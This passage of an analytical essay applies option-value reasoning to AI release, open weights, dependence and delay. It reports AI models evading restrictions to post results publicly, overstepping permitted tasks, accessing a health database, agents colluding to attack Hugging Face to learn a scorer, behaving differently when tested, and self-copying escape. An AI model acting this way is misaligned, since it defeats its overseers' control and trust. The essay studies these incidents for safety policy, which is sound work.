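Holding a model back before release is easier than withdrawing it afterwards. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). No customer had come to rely on it yet. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model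 After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), so users waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a better model.

A company can also open access in stages. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first. This is like developing a small plot of land before the rest, except that the company can later withdraw the testers' access.

### Publishing the weights

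In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model whose weights it planned to publish. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by Samaa TV, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." The company released its gpt-oss models that August.

A developer who publishes weights also gives up the ability to repair the model. Anthropic could block the Amazon technique because every request passed through its own servers. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can skip such screening and keep using the old version after the developer releases a safer one.

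A developer preserves less option value by withholding its weights if someone else will soon publish an equally capable model. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the best models, using a capability score that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

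"Not clearly better" is a lenient test, since the open model only had to score higher in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-estimates of the scores. If its central score had to be higher, the lag would be six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored about 152. That is above GPT-5 (150, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153, November 2025).

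Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on the public ones. And leading companies don't always release their best models.

Other measures give lags of about three to seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The lag may be longer for the most concerning abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

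### What one developer's restraint preserves

Some invented figures show how the lag limits the value of waiting. Suppose a leading model is harmless with probability 0.8 and dangerous with probability 0.2. Each month that its weights are public brings a benefit of 1 if it is harmless and does damage of 3 if it is dangerous. Someone else will publish an equally capable model after T months whatever this developer does, so only the first T months depend on her choice. Publishing now is worth

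T × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3) = 0.2T.

If she first runs a test that takes s months and reveals the truth, then publishes only if the model is harmless, she can expect

0.8 × (T − s).

With a lag of four months and a test that takes two, waiting is worth 1.6 and publishing now is worth 0.8. If the test takes more than three months, she should publish at once, because too little time would be left to benefit from a good result. In general, waiting is better when the test takes less than three quarters of the lag, so a lag of six months would allow four and a half months for testing.

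The example assumes that her decision doesn't affect her rivals. If other developers would learn from her weights, publishing would shorten the lag, so her restraint would preserve more. It will preserve less if her model is already a few months behind the best, because open models will match it sooner. The published lags describe how quickly open models caught up in the past, so applying them to today's best model is a forecast.

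If all the leading developers withheld their weights, they might preserve much more than one developer could alone. Epoch's figure doesn't measure that case, because open-weight developers kept publishing throughout the period it covers.

### Withholding can have permanent effects too

Withholding a model's weights preserves flexibility for the developer, who can still publish them later. An outside researcher who wants to examine the model can't make that choice, and the developer may never publish them.

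The Fable suspension also shows how much control someone has over a model if they can command the servers it runs on. A single order took the model away from users worldwide, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, returned at first only for US organisations that the government had approved. If the weights had been published, a foreign hospital or university could have kept using the model.

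The research that outsiders can't do in the meantime is mostly an ordinary loss from waiting, like the five years without Alaskan oil. People lose an option only if something permanent happens before a delayed study is done, for instance if banks build their systems around a model with a flaw that outsiders would have found.

Concentrated control could become permanent if the leading companies' revenue let them keep extending their lead. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion. But they also judge that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and other tasks that earned it, which suggests that the leaders have not yet shut out competitors.

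The lag affects the arguments on both sides of this dispute. If open models catch up in four months, one developer's secrecy prevents little misuse, but it also gives that developer exclusive access to its model's abilities for only about four months. If the lag were five years, secrecy would prevent much more misuse but also concentrate power much more.

A developer could share some of the option with the public by promising to publish the model after a fixed period unless tests find a specified danger, or by letting outside researchers study it in the meantime.

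### Publishing a method

A published method is as hard to recall as published weights, but people need skill and often a lot of computing power to use it. The harm also depends on whether anyone can respond. If someone publishes a way around the safeguards of a model on a company's servers, the company can block it, as Anthropic did in less than three weeks. If the weights are public, the same technique will keep working on every existing copy.

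A better training method is harder to counter. It may also stay useful for many generations of models, while any one set of weights soon goes out of date. Keeping the method secret helps only until someone else discovers it. Epoch's lag is for finished models, so the equivalent figure for ideas is a guess, but important methods probably don't stay secret for years, because rivals catch up in months.

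### Depending on AI

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. They argue that technologies can reach this point because people's lives come to depend on them. Electricity became irreversible without anyone deciding that it should. Removing it now would very likely cause a catastrophic loss of life, because healthcare and trade rely on it.

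AI companies are selling to organisations that could later find AI expensive to remove. Anthropic has announced that the IT company TCS will provide Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and that another, DXC, will build it into systems that banks and airlines rely on. These figures show how widely AI is spreading but not the probability of getting stuck with it, which Acemoglu and Lensman had to assume.

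The Fable suspension is weak evidence on how hard AI decisions are to undo. Customers had used the model for only three days and could switch to others, so it shows only that they could do without one model among many. It would be harder to change supplier after building several years of work around one company, and harder still to give up AI altogether.

Suppose that removing a system costs an organisation 5 in the first year, that this cost doubles each year, and that leaving a harmful system in place would cost 50. If the organisation learns in the fourth year that the system is harmful, it should pay 40 to remove it. If it learns this in the fifth year, removal is still possible but would cost 80, so it should keep the system and bear the harm.

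A second supplier or a working manual procedure could keep that cost down. If this backup held the fifth-year cost at 20 instead of 50, and there were a 20 per cent chance of bad news that year, it would save 0.2 × (50 − 20) = 6 on average. The organisation should pay up to 6 for the backup, even though it would probably never need it.

### Losing human skills

People who stop doing a task may find it harder to go back. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28 per cent of examinations before the centres adopted it, but in only about 22 per cent afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may explain part of the fall. It also doesn't show how quickly the doctors could have regained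 the skill, which determines how reversible the loss is.

A doctor who is out of practice can probably recover much faster than a profession that has stopped training beginners. Once the last experienced people retire, nobody is left to teach the next group or to notice when the AI is wrong. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, describes how engineers get to know a particular computer system by being on call when it fails, and expects AI to absorb more and more of this knowledge. If that happens, fewer engineers will acquire it, and a firm may discover the gap only during a failure that the AI can't fix. Li thinks other knowledge, such as a cancer doctor's sense of what a patient wants, exists only in the conversation itself, so no manual could preserve it.

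### Systems that act outside their operators' control

Operators can switch off most AI systems, but they can't always undo what those systems have done. Rai mentions an experimental OpenAI model that accessed an Australian health system's database. Shutting down such a model ends the intrusion, but anyone who has copied the records still has them. Li gives similar examples from authorised work, such as a $500 million trade that takes one keystroke.

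Li goes further, citing Arrow and Fisher to claim that AI systems designed to maximise expected utility will commit too early. But Arrow and Fisher's planner also maximises an expected payoff. An AI system would commit too early only if its designers left later learning out of the calculation, as the analysts of dams did.

The option to switch a system off is useful only if its operators know that something has gone wrong, and they can learn of a problem long after it happened. OpenAI, for example, has said that its review of how newer models behaved in testing could turn up further incidents.

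The extreme case is an AI system that copies itself to computers its operators don't control. This would be like publishing the system's weights without anyone having decided to, and the system might also act to avoid removal. Finding every copy could take days or be impossible, and the 2026 incidents are a poor basis for an estimate.

### Permanent rule and extinction

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI surveillance could irreversibly change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent, though they think this depends more on politics than on technology. Many regimes that looked permanent have fallen, sometimes because soldiers and officials stopped obeying. A government that could replace those people with AI might be harder to remove, but any claim that it would be permanent is still a forecast. This danger doesn't clearly favour either publishing or withholding model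 weights, because a government could use published models to watch its citizens or gain power from exclusive access to withheld ones.

Extinction would remove every option. In most of the other cases, people who receive bad news can at least limit the damage or act differently next time. After extinction they could do neither, so learning can help only if the warning comes beforehand. That warning would have to come from tests, theory and accidents that people survive, none of which gives a reliable probability for an event that has never happened.

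## Does option value support delaying advanced AI?

One argument for delaying advanced AI is that people would have time to learn about its dangers first. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to agree on shared safety rules. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused.

According to Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the related argument that slowing down could allow a year or two for safety research and testing. Gan also describes options that the AI Futures Project, a research group, has listed for slowing the leading companies, including a temporary pause and a cap on each company's monthly risk of causing an existential catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further and want a global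 ban.

Others doubt that a slowdown would help. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, concludes that under many assumptions it would be best for people alive today if advanced AI were developed quickly, with only a brief pause before full deployment. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, argues that making developers pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology in advance, though nobody could collect damages after extinction.

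An argument for delay based on option value needs five premises:

1. Going ahead may close options that delay keeps open.
2. Useful evidence will arrive during the delay.
3. Decisions will respond to that evidence.
4. The delay costs less than the option is worth.
5. Whoever delays actually holds the option, so a rival can't destroy it by going first.

### When does a year's delay pay?

Some invented figures show how the premises fit together. Suppose that, compared with never launching, an advanced AI system is worth 100 if it is safe and −400 if it is not, and that the chance it is unsafe is 10 per cent. Launching now is worth

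0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50.

A year's delay costs 10. With probability p, decisive evidence arrives during the year and reveals whether the system is safe, and the developer then launches only a safe one. Otherwise she launches anyway at the end of the year. Waiting is worth

90p + 50(1 − p) − 10 = 40 + 40p.

She should therefore wait if p is above 25 per cent. The evidence is worth up to 40 because that is the expected loss from launching an unsafe system.

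She gets this benefit only if she acts on the evidence and no rival launches first. If there is only a 50 per cent chance of both, the benefit is halved and p has to be above 50 per cent.

| Chance of decisive evidence | Advantage of waiting if the evidence is sure to count | Advantage if it has a 50% chance of counting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6 | −8 |
| 25% | 0 | −5 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 75% | 20 | 5 |
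| 100% | 30 | 10 |

Delay can also allow time to make the system safer, which is ordinary prevention rather than option value. If a year of research lowered the risk from 10 to 8 per cent, launching at the end of the year would be worth 60 before subtracting the loss from delay. Waiting would then break even without any chance of decisive evidence. Amodei's argument relies partly on this kind of prevention.

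On these figures, launching is worse than never launching if the risk is above 20 per cent. Someone who thinks the risk is that high doesn't need option value to oppose a launch. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, regard disaster as almost certain.

### Does going ahead close more options than delay?

The first premise holds only if people can't repair the loss. If they could contain an unsafe system after launch at a cost of 50, launching now would be worth 85, while waiting would be worth at most 80, even if it were certain to produce decisive evidence. The premise is therefore weak for a model that a company can withdraw from its servers, and much stronger for a system that could escape human control.

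Delaying advanced AI may also close off options. Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, and that enforcing it could require a powerful control apparatus. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so AI would advance dangerously fast once the pause ended.

These risks weaken the first premise, just as the case for acting early to save a lake is weaker when the money spent on a sewage plant can't be recovered. A pause that expires unless governments renew it would make a permanent ban less likely. It would not prevent the sudden advance afterwards unless it also covered research on algorithms or limited how fast companies could use their new chips.

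### What did the pauses of 2026 teach?

OpenAI's experience offers some evidence on the second premise. In 2026 its staff began limited use of an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had missed. In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions, then posted the results on a public website.

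OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of its actions. When OpenAI recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught much more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the misbehaviour they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

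The failures came to light because people ran the model. OpenAI would probably not have found them otherwise, and the pause gave it time to respond. But running the model also had a lasting effect outside the company. Although OpenAI quickly closed the public posting, other developers had already copied the method in it.

The July attack on Hugging Face also revealed a problem through use, but it harmed outsiders more. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of tasks, some of which had mistakenly been made impossible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how the automated scorer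 worked.

OpenAI later explained that its monitoring had focused on internal use and large training runs, which it considered the highest risk, but the attack came from an evaluation.

Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the agents' behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that fully investigating such questions could take weeks or months. Delay is clearly useful here because investigators can study existing records without waiting for another attack.

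After the attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to isolate its systems better and expand monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while using smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment" (quoted in Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). So even during this pause, some of the evidence came from running AI systems.

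OpenAI also built a test based on the attack. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra never did. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

These results are encouraging but far from decisive. The first test checks for a failure OpenAI already knew about, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. The evidence also may not apply to the next model, as the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra showed.

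Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 was similar. Outside researchers found the weakness by using the model, and the company then needed time to fix it. At both companies, people learned most by combining limited use with time to study the results. The second premise is therefore more plausible for a delay that lets small, closely watched runs continue than for a complete halt.

### How much can a safety test settle?

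Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80 per cent risk would pass five such tests only about 3 times in 10,000. But a system with a 20 per cent risk would pass all five 33 per cent of the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk 59 per cent of the time. If risks of 10 and 20 per cent seemed equally likely beforehand, five passes would raise the probability that the risk is 10 per cent only from 50 to 64 per cent.

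Such tests can reveal that a system is terrible but not that it is safe enough. They still improve decisions in his model, and can either lengthen or shorten the best delay. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, testing raises the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 per cent. In another, where later safety research progresses faster, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15 to 17 per cent. There, people gain more from earlier launches after good results than they lose from the extra risk.

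### Would developers act on bad news?

OpenAI's pauses show that a company can respond to evidence. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. The company's safety framework required it to have adequate safeguards before continuing.

But the framework could change. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it, partly because much of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Sam Altman had also said that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic replied that its own commitment to safety had not changed and that its safeguards prevented such behaviour.

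These pauses lasted weeks, and each ended when the company thought it had fixed the problem. They are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if tests pointed to a danger that might take years to fix. By then the developer would have spent heavily on the model, and investors and customers would be waiting for it.

People also have to notice the evidence. According to METR, OpenAI later reported that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, about two months before the attack. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. If that is right, a developer who waits for a clearer warning may never get one.

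A developer could make it more likely that evidence is acted on by deciding in advance which test results would stop a launch, and by giving outsiders access to those results. In the calculation, if that likelihood rises from 50 to 100 per cent, the probability of finding decisive evidence can be half as high and still justify waiting.

### How much safety does a month buy?

Delaying AI makes it safer only if researchers use the time to develop protections, and nobody has measured how well they do so. Gan models a company that must keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling and reach each stage of development no more than 12 months late, so that a rival doesn't overtake it.

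In his scenario the final model would, without protection, be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If all the company's computing power went into that research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction about 17 months. The company has 30 months, because development takes 18 at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more. Safety research must therefore be at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. It must be more productive than that, since the company also needs computing power to develop the model.

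Gan mainly proposes doing the safety research first and then following the original development path. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to follow that path, instead of half. It can use the rest for safety research and serving customers.

At full speed, the scenario has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Putting all spare computing power into safety under the proposal lowers this to 8 per cent, even at the lowest research productivity at which both promises can be kept. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, 7.5 months of initial research is enough to keep both promises, and customers lose about 4 per cent.

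These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they are not estimates of the actual danger. In the model, the effect of a pause also depends on how a company uses it. If the company uses all its computing power to serve customers, it learns nothing about safety while people remain exposed to the AI models already in use.

### How much is lost growth worth?

The most obvious drawback of delay is slower economic growth. In "The AI Dilemma" (2024), Charles Jones asks how long society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might cause human extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on γ, the parameter from the earlier consumption models that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

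Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and that people would now give up 6 per cent of their consumption to avoid that risk. The growth is worth more to them than avoiding the risk, so they should run the AI. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less relative to staying alive. They should stop once they would give up 10 per cent of their consumption to avoid the same risk.

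If γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by about 55 and carries a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is about 4 per cent. In that case, even unlimited consumption would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14 per cent. Lost growth is a weak argument against delay if γ is 2 or more and the delay would greatly reduce the risk. But Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would make them live longer.

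Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner study another way delay could do harm. An earlier paper by Aschenbrenner argued that society may be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period. The outcome depends on how quickly technology raises the danger, how well safety spending reduces it, and how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

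If a dangerous period has a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction and lasts 30 years, the total risk is 26 per cent. If faster progress shortens the period to 15 years, the total falls to 14 per cent. Gan explains that Trammell and Aschenbrenner separate this kind of risk, which builds up over time, from the risk that comes with each technological advance. Moving more slowly doesn't by itself reduce the second kind. Delay therefore lowers total risk only if it makes the next advance safer by more than it adds to the risk of staying at the current level of technology.

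### How many lives does waiting cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom thinks that a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might prevent most of these deaths. He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below

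1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the limit would be 33 per cent.

These limits apply when the only choice is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers reduce the risk, which can favour a delay even when the risk is well below 97 per cent. The table shows the best delays in his model when people don't discount the future.

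| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk that a launch fails starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by about 2 percentage points. In his model, each person also has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year. Since an immediate launch would have had an 80 per cent chance of success, waiting also lowers each person's chance of benefiting by about 2 points. The two effects nearly cancel, so the best delay is only 8 months. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, it rises to 2.6 years.

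The 2.5 per cent comes from assuming that people with an average of 40 years left face the same chance of death every year, but deaths are concentrated in old age. The 62 million deaths a year are about 0.75 per cent of a world population of about 8.2 billion, so the loss from the first year of waiting would be about 0.6 percentage points, not 2. Bostrom's simple model therefore understates the case for a short delay, though the death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged.

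Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research progresses fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, advanced AI is five years away and would have a 20 per cent risk if people could launch it today. If they could speed up its development as much as they liked, they should build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark likewise writes that slowing down might make sense at the very end, but is risky.

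The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, which is a major limitation. If future generations also count, extinction is a far greater loss, while a delay of a few years does them little harm. Bostrom notes his earlier finding that very long delays could be justified on this view if they made extinction less likely. A reply in the paper's online discussion, apparently by Bostrom, says he would not endorse the paper's narrower view all things considered.

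### What if a rival won't wait?

The calculation for a single developer assumed at first that nobody else could launch during the delay. A firm without rivals may wait until a project is worth far more than it costs. But in Steven Grenadier's 2002 model, competition drives firms to invest when the expected profit is close to zero, because the value of waiting almost disappears when rivals may take the opportunity first.

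Suppose two companies, A and B, face the AI decision above, and decisive evidence is certain to arrive within a year. If they launch at the same time, they split the benefit of 100 equally. Otherwise the first to launch gets it all. Each bears half the loss of 400 if the system is unsafe, and half the cost of 10 if both wait. The table gives A's expected payoff first and then B's.

| | B waits | B launches now |
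|---|---|---|
| A waits | 40, 40 | −20, 70 |
| A launches now | 70, −20 | 25, 25 |

Each company expects 40 if both wait and 25 if both launch. But if B waits, A can gain 70 by launching, and if B launches, A loses 20 by waiting. B faces the same choice, so both launch. The evidence would have been good enough to justify waiting, but neither company can keep the option open alone.

An agreement with penalties could restore the incentive to wait. A company that trusts its rival to wait will also wait if the penalty for launching early is more than 30. If it expects the rival to launch early, the penalty must be more than 45. If inspectors would detect only half of early launches, both figures double. A workable agreement therefore needs a way to monitor development as well as a promise to slow down.

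Sharing the benefits would also help. If the first company to launch got only 60 per cent of them, it would expect 34 from launching early and would prefer to wait with its rival. But it would still launch if it thought the rival was about to, so even with sharing, each company would need to trust the other to wait.

Bostrom lists several ways an international pause could fail. Some countries might cheat, and development could move to secret programmes or less careful developers. An exemption for national security could shift work from companies to the military. Even an unsuccessful attempt at a pause might intensify competition by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance.

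A leading developer can still delay briefly without an agreement and keep its lead. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. A pause of a few months before launch could end before the rival caught up, but the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain might be too long unless rivals also slowed down.
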